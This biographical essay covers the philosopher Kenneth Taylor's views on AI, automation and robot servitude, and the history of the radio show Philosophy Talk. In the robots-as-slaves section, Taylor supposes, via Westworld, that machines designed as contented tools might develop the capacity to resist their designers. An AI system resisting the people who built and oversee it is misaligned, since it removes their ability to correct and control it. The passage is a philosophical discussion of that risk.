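Taylor expected AI to "wreak havoc" long before anyone knew how to reverse-engineer the human mind. He told Schneider that reverse-engineering the mind was one task and "just building any possible intelligence you can" was another. AI researchers had begun by taking human intelligence as their model, he said, but it is only one form among others. If we could survey 100,000 planets with intelligent life, human intelligence might turn out to be nothing special.

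This has turned out to be one of his better predictions. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) describes how AI and cognitive science progressed together from the 1950s until companies bet that they could get superhuman AI simply by training models on enough language.

Schneider agreed that machines need not resemble the brain. She expected "savant systems", brilliant in many ways and deficient in others. But she thought AI would need some general intelligence, an ability to connect different subjects, before it could put nearly everyone out of work. Professors and therapists, for example, have to make such connections all the time.

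Taylor thought she was too optimistic. He argued that no single system has to do everything if, for each task, some AI does it better than people. He mentioned CheXNeXt, an algorithm from Andrew Ng's group at Stanford, which he said was better than radiologists at interpreting medical images. But in the 2018 study, which used chest X-rays, CheXNeXt was about as accurate as radiologists on ten of fourteen conditions, better on one and worse on three. That was still impressive, but radiologists do more than read chest X-rays.

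Taylor had a better argument about professors. Technology can already spread the best teacher's lectures to the whole world, so universities might need far fewer professors even if no machine can teach. He expected such technologies to converge with AI in a "pincer effect" and make most human labor obsolete. He thought retraining would not help for long, because workers who reached each higher level of skill would find that AI could already do the work.

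He had discussed the subject two years earlier in Philosophy Talk's *A World Without Work*, with Debra Satz as his co-host. He opened that episode by praising labor-saving inventions and told Satz that she sounded like a Luddite. He may have become more worried by 2019, or he may just have taken the other side. Their guest, Juliana Bidadanure of the Stanford Basic Income Lab, accepted that automation could eliminate many jobs but doubted that it could replace all human labor, since communities will always need work done.

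Jacobin's *The Sorcerer’s Apprentice Problem in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a different reason to doubt Taylor's prediction. It argues that earlier technological revolutions made labor more fragmented, more closely watched and more alienated, but did not eliminate it. Taylor could reply that earlier machines left people many things they could still do better than machines, and that the past is a poor guide if AI leaves none.

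### Robots as slaves

A caller from Oakland complained that Philosophy Talk avoided political economy and warned of "automated feudalism", with mass unemployment and a few people at the top. Taylor denied that the show avoided the subject. He said that people have always wanted complicated tools and that a slave is the "coolest tool imaginable", except that human beings revolt because they do not want to be tools. AI, he said, might let designers separate the useful features of human beings from those that make them resist. It would then "reintroduce slavery under another name", which he called a capitalist imperative.

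Taylor thought this would hurt free workers as well. He said slavery held back poor white Southerners because they could not compete with slaves for certain kinds of work and had to take whatever the owning class offered. The historian Keri Leigh Merritt made a similar case in *Masterless Men* (2017). An employer with robots could likewise threaten to replace dissatisfied workers with machines. This part of the argument holds whether or not the robots are conscious, since any cheap substitute weakens a worker's position. But it depends on who owns the robots, and Schneider pointed out that the owners would be whoever holds the rights to the algorithms, which at present means very few people.

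What we would owe the robots depends much more on whether they are conscious. Schneider held that a machine with phenomenal consciousness, meaning that it feels like something to be that machine, would deserve moral consideration, and that forcing it to work would be akin to slavery. Taylor asked about machines designed to enjoy being tools. This reminded Schneider of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where the rulers alter the lowest class to accept their place.

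Taylor rejected the comparison. He argued that Huxley's rulers deny human beings a life they could otherwise have had, but a robot has no "biological destiny" and would have only the aims its designers gave it. A later caller, Malcolm, suggested that removing something from a complete being is different from making a being that never had it, and Taylor agreed. Schneider still thought it wrong to create a sentient being and then warp it so that it only wants to serve.

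Taylor was right that the two cases differ, but his argument would justify too much. Suppose biologists could write a human genome from scratch and designed one for a person who would be happy to serve. They would not have taken anything from this person, who would never have existed otherwise, yet most of us would be appalled. If Taylor replied that any human being has a human destiny, he would have to explain why belonging to a species matters more than what a being can think and feel. In 2020 Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued that if people create AI with the moral status of a human, they should give it a proper sense of its own worth, which would rule out Taylor's contented servants.

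Taylor thought that trying to build such machines would be dangerous, and he used the television series *Westworld* as an example. Designers imagine they can find a "sweet spot" where robots are as useful as people but lack whatever makes people resist being used. He said nobody knows exactly what that is, and the robots might develop it on their own.

### A bundle of abilities

Schneider responded to this danger by developing tests for machine consciousness. In one, doctors would replace parts of the brain that underlie conscious experience with chips. If patients lost none of their experience, then robots made with the same chips could be conscious too. But a chip that perfectly copied the function of the brain tissue would also leave the patient's speech unchanged, so a patient whose experience had faded might still say that everything was fine.

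Taylor instead doubted that there was a single line we could recognize and decide not to cross, because consciousness is only one of a "bundle" of things that humans have. They also have selves, set their own goals and are free in some sense that philosophers still have to explain. He reminded Schneider that John Locke defined a person as a being that can consider itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places, and asked whether a machine could do that without phenomenal consciousness. Schneider guessed that Locke had assumed the two went together, and she found it remarkable that AI lets us imagine one without the other.

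Another caller suggested that freedom is what matters morally. Taylor took up the idea, adding that many conscious beings do not seem to be free. Schneider did not want to base an argument on free will when many philosophers deny that anyone has it. Taylor agreed that the issue was messy, but he saw that as a reason not to expect engineers to settle it. He said that people who rush to create conscious or free machines without first working out what a self is "don't know what we're talking about", and he included himself in the "we".

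Taylor was working on a related problem when he died. According to the Daily, one of his two other unfinished books, "Toward a Natural History of Normativity", was to explain ethical, linguistic, epistemic and logical norms in naturalistic terms. If being a person involves holding oneself to norms, such an account would help explain what a machine would need to be a person.

### What people would become

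In his post "Should Algorithms Decide?", Taylor observed that people are delegating more and more morally difficult decisions to computers, and he found it hard to blame anyone for being alarmed. In "When Driverless Cars Must Choose", he asked whether readers would trust their safety to an algorithm that might sacrifice them to save others. A car might, for example, have to choose between hitting several pedestrians and swerving into a wall. In a 2016 study of such cases by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, most people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, but preferred to ride in cars that would protect them.

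Taylor drew on John Stuart Mill when he considered whether to build machines that could replace people. In *On Liberty*, Mill imagined automatons in human form that could build houses, fight battles, try legal cases and even say prayers. He thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange men and women for them, because among the things that people can perfect, "the first in importance surely is man himself". Taylor concluded that the only question worth asking about such AI is what we would become if we used it. He thought people had to answer it collectively, and could not settle it by appealing to a company's profits or to scientific curiosity.

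Taylor did not think that nature knows best, and he had no objection to designing things as such. In the broadcast he mentioned another essay by Mill, which denies that nature has any wisdom to follow. But the passage in *On Liberty* supports less than Taylor wanted it to. Mill was arguing against conformity, and a few lines later he compares human nature to a tree that has to grow in its own way. Mill imagined replacing people with automatons, not letting automatons do the work while people do something else.

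Taylor had to add that "our work is us" to turn this into a warning about automation. Schneider thought that, with good regulation, people could learn to understand themselves differently and spend their time on families and hobbies. Landy remarked that Aristotle and Marx had been optimistic about handing over our work. Taylor agreed about Marx but kept his own view. His claim about work is easier to believe of a philosophy professor's job than of the demeaning jobs he and Bidadanure had discussed in 2017.

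## Philosophy Talk, from 2002 to the present

Philosophy Talk, where Taylor aired these views about machines and work, began as Perry's idea. Long before he met Taylor, Perry had been listening to Car Talk, a public radio show on which two brothers joked with callers about their cars. He thought that if people could enjoy that, they could surely enjoy philosophy. He wanted a partner, some callers and a slot on KZSU, Stanford's student station. As he recalled in Philosophy Talk's memorial broadcast, the first friend he asked told him he was crazy, and another called it a great idea but declined. Years later he asked Taylor, expecting another refusal, but Taylor said it was a terrific idea.

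### Getting on the air

Taylor gave the fullest account of what followed in *Philosophy Talk Podcast*, an interview with the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association). A Stanford office called Media Solutions, which adapted academic work for the media, assigned the two men a producer, a videographer who specialized in time-lapse photography of growing plants. They recorded a pilot on the question "Would you want to live forever?", with the philosophers John Fischer and Chris Bobonich as guests, and took it to the Public Radio Conference, a meeting of executives from all over the country. None of the three knew anything about public radio, not even that most of its segments last about eight minutes. Taylor said the Stanford name helped somewhat, but most people lost interest when they heard the word "philosophy".

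Ben Manilla, an independent producer from San Francisco who was there to market his own shows, took a copy. A few weeks later he met them for lunch and advised them never to play it for anyone else. But he saw potential in the idea and thought he could train the two professors for radio. With his help they won the support of Stanford's provost, John Etchemendy, for a more professional attempt. Etchemendy was a philosopher and a former student of Perry's. That must have helped, though Taylor doubted Etchemendy would have backed them without Manilla's pitch.

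They made two new pilots and offered them to KQED, the leading public station in the Bay Area. Its program director asked three assistants whether they would put the show on the air. All three apparently said yes, but she turned it down. Taylor wasn't sure why, but he had once heard her say at a meeting that her station had no room for experimentation. KALW, a smaller and more adventurous station in San Francisco, took the show, and so did Oregon Public Broadcasting. The third was a small station in Riverside, California, which agreed largely because of Fischer's efforts.

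*Guide to Philosophy Talk SC1118* (Schneider, Johnson and Hartwig, 2020), a catalogue of the recordings in Stanford's archives, dates the show's first episode, on George W. Bush's doctrine of preemptive self-defense, to 13 January 2004. Almost forty episodes date from that year. Stanford News reports that Taylor and Perry founded the show in 2005, and Perry gave the same year in his written tribute, but that is at least a year too late. The guide also lists two pilots from 2002, "Can Machines Think?" and "Terrorism". These are probably the pair that Taylor and Perry made with Manilla, since neither is about living forever, the subject of their abandoned first pilot. Both are dated 1 January 2002, which looks like an archivist's placeholder, so only the year is likely to be reliable. Taylor and Perry returned to the subject of living forever in the second episode.

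### An hour on one question

Each hour-long episode covers one topic. The hosts open with about five minutes of argument, often defending positions they don't hold but think a reasonable person could. The Roving Philosophical Reporter then presents a short segment on how the topic comes up in ordinary life. A guest, usually an academic, joins the hosts, and in Taylor's time listeners phoned in. Near the end the humorist Merle Kessler, under the name Ian Shoales, delivers a very fast monologue as the "Sixty-Second Philosopher". The guest on the episode *Cognitive Bias* was the psychologist Brian Nosek, and Shoales came on after 46 minutes to consider whether political name-calling works as a kind of mental shortcut.

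Taylor discovered that Stanford would pay undergraduates to help professors with projects, so he had them do research for the show and suggest topics and guests. Graduate students ran this system until the university agreed to fund a professional director of research for three years. Laura Maguire, whose doctoral work Taylor had supervised, got the job. Perry complained that most of Taylor's ideas meant more work, but he admitted that this one was very good.

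Taylor also vowed that the show would take on only topics where the hosts could defend more than one position on rational grounds, so none of its climate episodes argues that the planet isn't warming. In KALW's *A Life Of The Mind, On-Air* (2026), the show's senior producer, Devon Strolovitch, traces this rule to "Marriage and the State", a February 2004 episode. Taylor had looked for good non-religious arguments for denying marriage to same-sex couples and found none.

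The rule spares listeners sham debates, but the hosts have to judge which debates are real. In 2004 most Americans opposed same-sex marriage, many of them for religious reasons, and a show that sets those reasons aside offers them little. The show did sometimes discuss religion. Perry could remember only one guest who left Taylor speechless, a Christian philosopher discussing the problem of evil. One of the hosts asked how Jews should feel about the Holocaust if it was part of God's plan for the best of all possible worlds. The guest said they should be grateful for the chance to witness something of the plan.

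When asked for his five favorite episodes, Taylor said it was hard to choose because different kinds of episodes had different purposes. An episode about a single thinker, such as Frantz Fanon or Simone de Beauvoir, only had to make listeners want to read more. He thought episodes on politics and culture had a harder test to meet, because the hosts had to get listeners to see a philosophical question in a topic like online bullying, where few people would see one. Other episodes dealt with the implications and limits of science, or with "evergreen" questions such as what beauty is. A few times a year the team also produced a more heavily edited program, such as the Dionysus Awards for the year's most philosophically compelling movies.

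Taylor most enjoyed performing for an audience, and by 2019 the team was recording about a third of the shows in front of live audiences, with video, audience questions and live music. Shoales believed the jazz combo was Taylor's idea. The institutions that invited the show paid for it, and they included high schools, homes for the elderly and the Smithsonian Institution. In 2012, at the Public Radio Program Directors Conference in Las Vegas, the team recorded an episode on prostitution and the sex trade for an audience of people who chose programs for a living. Public radio executives had responded coldly to the show's first pilot about ten years earlier.

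### Reasoning with strangers

Taylor wanted the show to demonstrate that thinking and reasoned discussion matter. Krista Lawlor, who chaired Stanford's philosophy department when he died, told Stanford Magazine that he wanted everybody to have a chance to become "more philosophically minded", but did not want them all to major in philosophy. One live episode, with the psychologist Steven Pinker, was about whether reason can save us. Taylor's own work on that question helps explain why he thought philosophers should talk to the public.

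In several papers, including "Charting the Landscape of Reason", Taylor argued that reasoning well does not guarantee agreement. As his former student Manuel Vargas explained in the memorial broadcast, two people may both reason well and still reach different conclusions, because they start from different places in history and culture, and nothing in the universe at large decides between them. Taylor thought that people should still recognize each other as sources of reasons and get on with the "messy retail business" of making their case, without any promise of agreement. Where they continued to disagree, he recommended "begrudging tolerance", which Landy described as a midpoint between mutual disdain and constant mutual affirmation.

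Vargas liked this but thought people also have to be open to the possibility that talking to others will change how they see their own reasons. He seems right, since people can tolerate each other without talking. With that addition, Taylor's view makes a decent case for public philosophy. If people can reach agreement only by persuading one another, philosophers who talk only to philosophers will not contribute much to it. The show's popularity is weak evidence of whether an hour of radio persuades anybody.

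### Many stations, little money

By the end of 2019, more than 100 stations in several countries carried Philosophy Talk. But in the interview published on the APA's blog in January 2019, Taylor warned that unless the show found a workable financial model, it would probably end, "perhaps within a year".

Stations paid nothing for the show, so each new one brought listeners but no income. Someone had warned Taylor that about 70 percent of them would drop it if he charged a fee. Stanford had paid the full cost only at the beginning. Taylor was grateful for its continued support but called the university a "double-edge sword", because potential donors assumed that Stanford could write a big check. Stanford's rules, the show's nonprofit status and its fairly small audience also made it hard to sell sponsorship.

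That left listeners and foundations as sources of money. The team asked for donations and sold subscriptions to its archive, with modest results. "Nobody wants to pay us for anything," Taylor said. The only grant-giver he singled out as helpful was the John Templeton Foundation, which sponsored an eight-episode series about the cosmos. The National Endowment for the Humanities, the federal agency that funds such projects, had turned him down about ten times. He once attacked its "stupidity" online, which he conceded might not have been the best idea. The most painful cutback was parting with Manilla, who had worked with them since the second attempt at a pilot.

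Taylor was also short of hosts. When Perry retired from the show in 2017, Landy and the political philosopher Debra Satz agreed to share his place. Satz then became dean of Stanford's School of Humanities and Sciences and gave up regular hosting. Taylor hoped to find another woman as part-time co-host, preferably from Stanford, but all the likely candidates refused.

### Taylor's death and the tributes

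Taylor died unexpectedly at home at the age of 65, on 2 December 2019 according to Stanford News or 3 December according to Stanford Magazine. KVPR, a public station in California, shared a note with its listeners in which the show's producers wrote that his "booming charismatic radio voice" was on each of the show's 500 episodes, though that number must be rounded.

On 29 December Landy, Satz and Perry devoted an episode to Taylor. Satz remembered that he would not let a guest or co-host avoid a question, which was mostly a virtue but sometimes had a downside. Shoales said that Taylor sometimes drove him crazy, for example by suggesting he wear a beret at live shows. Vargas recalled that in the mid-1990s Taylor sat on the dissertation committees of nine or ten students at once, some working on subjects far from his own. When Maguire was close to giving up on her doctorate, Taylor told her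 that some graduate students have far too much confidence and that she had too little. More than twenty first-year students recorded thanks, many introducing themselves as first-generation or low-income.

Taylor's family asked people to donate to Philosophy Talk in his memory. Stanford still accepts gifts for the show's production through its *Kenneth Taylor Memorial* page, and if the show ends, the chair of the philosophy department will decide how to use any remaining money. Stanford postponed the memorial it had planned for April 2020, and the philosophy department held a reception in his honor in April 2023.

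### "Why America Is Not a Nation"

Maguire thought the radio show had changed Taylor as a philosopher. Every week Taylor had to know something about a new topic, often one from the news, and this drew him into political theory. He left an unfinished manuscript called "Farewell to the Republic We Once Dreamed of", according to KALW's *American Futures (Ken Taylor Memorial Episode)* (2023). It may not have been far along, because Maguire described it as the book Taylor planned to write after *Referring to the World*.

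The best guide to the manuscript's argument is a June 2018 post, "Why America Is Not a Nation", which the show later republished under the manuscript's title, *Farewell to the Republic We Once Dreamt of?* In it, Taylor (2018) distinguished two kinds of nation. A nation in the first sense is a working state, with a central government that can make laws and defend itself. The United States is one, as were the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's Iraq. A nation in the second sense is a shared project. Its citizens have bonds of sympathy, respect and tolerance, and they regard their common commitments as part of who they are. The Kurds are a nation in this sense, although they have no state.

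Taylor claimed that America is only a state and a place. He suspected that an alien anthropologist who ignored official declarations and studied what Americans are committed to in their hearts would find their devotion to democracy and equality rather shallow. He doubted this was new. If America had ever been a shared project, he argued, it was one for the few, since the country had enslaved, exploited or killed many of its inhabitants in the name of its supposedly common purposes. He also pointed to the habit of calling some citizens "real Americans". He did not assume that shared projects are good, and said Nazi Germany had arguably been a true nation for a while.

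This mattered to him because states without a shared project can be fragile. The Communist Party, the secret police and the army had held the Soviet Union together, and when they weakened, it soon ceased to exist. America's institutions are more democratic, but Taylor thought they could fail too. He believed that Americans were moving from disagreement, where people can still have a useful conversation, toward "incommensurability", where they hardly can. He blamed, among other things, the internet, the decline of unions, gerrymandering and media companies that profit from telling people what they already believe. He proposed a new republic, with a constitution free of the old one's compromises over slavery, and noted that the French are on their fifth republic.

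The remedy fits badly with the diagnosis, because if Americans can hardly talk to each other, they are unlikely to agree on a new constitution, which takes more agreement than living under the one they have. The comparison with the Soviet Union is also loose. The Soviet Union broke up along the borders of republics that had their own languages and national movements, while Americans who despise each other's politics often live in the same town. And because Taylor declined to judge whether other countries are shared projects, he could not show that failing to be one endangers a state. His papers on reason suggest a more modest hope, that a country whose citizens grudgingly tolerate each other might last quite well without a common project.

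Maguire once combined Taylor's political writings into an April Fools' post announcing that Taylor would run for president in 2020, and many people cheered him on. In "American Futures", the memorial episode of 31 December 2023, Landy and his new co-host discussed Taylor's fears with the political scientist Barbara Walter and two other scholars, asking whether the country faced authoritarian rule, a "national divorce" or even civil war.

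### The show after Taylor

Ray Briggs, then a Stanford philosophy professor and a frequent guest, became co-host at Landy's invitation after Taylor's death. In June 2023 the show won a grant from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which had often turned Taylor down. Stanford Department of Philosophy's *Philosophy Talk Wins NEH Grant for "Wise Women" Series* (2023) announced sixteen episodes on women philosophers, beginning with Hypatia of Alexandria. In April 2025, with the second season almost finished, the Trump administration terminated the grant. Philosophy Talk lost $38,000 in expected funding and warned listeners that its future was "on the line". The team still completed the series that summer.

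Landy and Briggs also made the podcast and its archive free, as Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Beloved podcast 'Philosophy Talk' now available for free* reports. Taylor had put the podcast behind a paywall because he thought this was the most viable way for the show to support itself. Landy explained that philosophy should be for everyone, and that Socrates walked around badgering people and did not charge them. That is a good reason to want the show to be free, but it doesn't address how to fund it, and in Plato's *Apology* Socrates offers his poverty as proof that he never took a fee.

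The show was still on the air in November 2026, almost eight years after Taylor's warning. It has produced more than 600 episodes, and KALW broadcasts it on Sunday mornings. The show's *About Us* page lists Landy and Briggs, who has moved to the University of Chicago, as its regular hosts, though others sometimes host. Landy hosted *Daniel Kahneman and the Fallible Mind*, part of a series on Jewish thinkers, with Blakey Vermeule, a professor of literature at Stanford.
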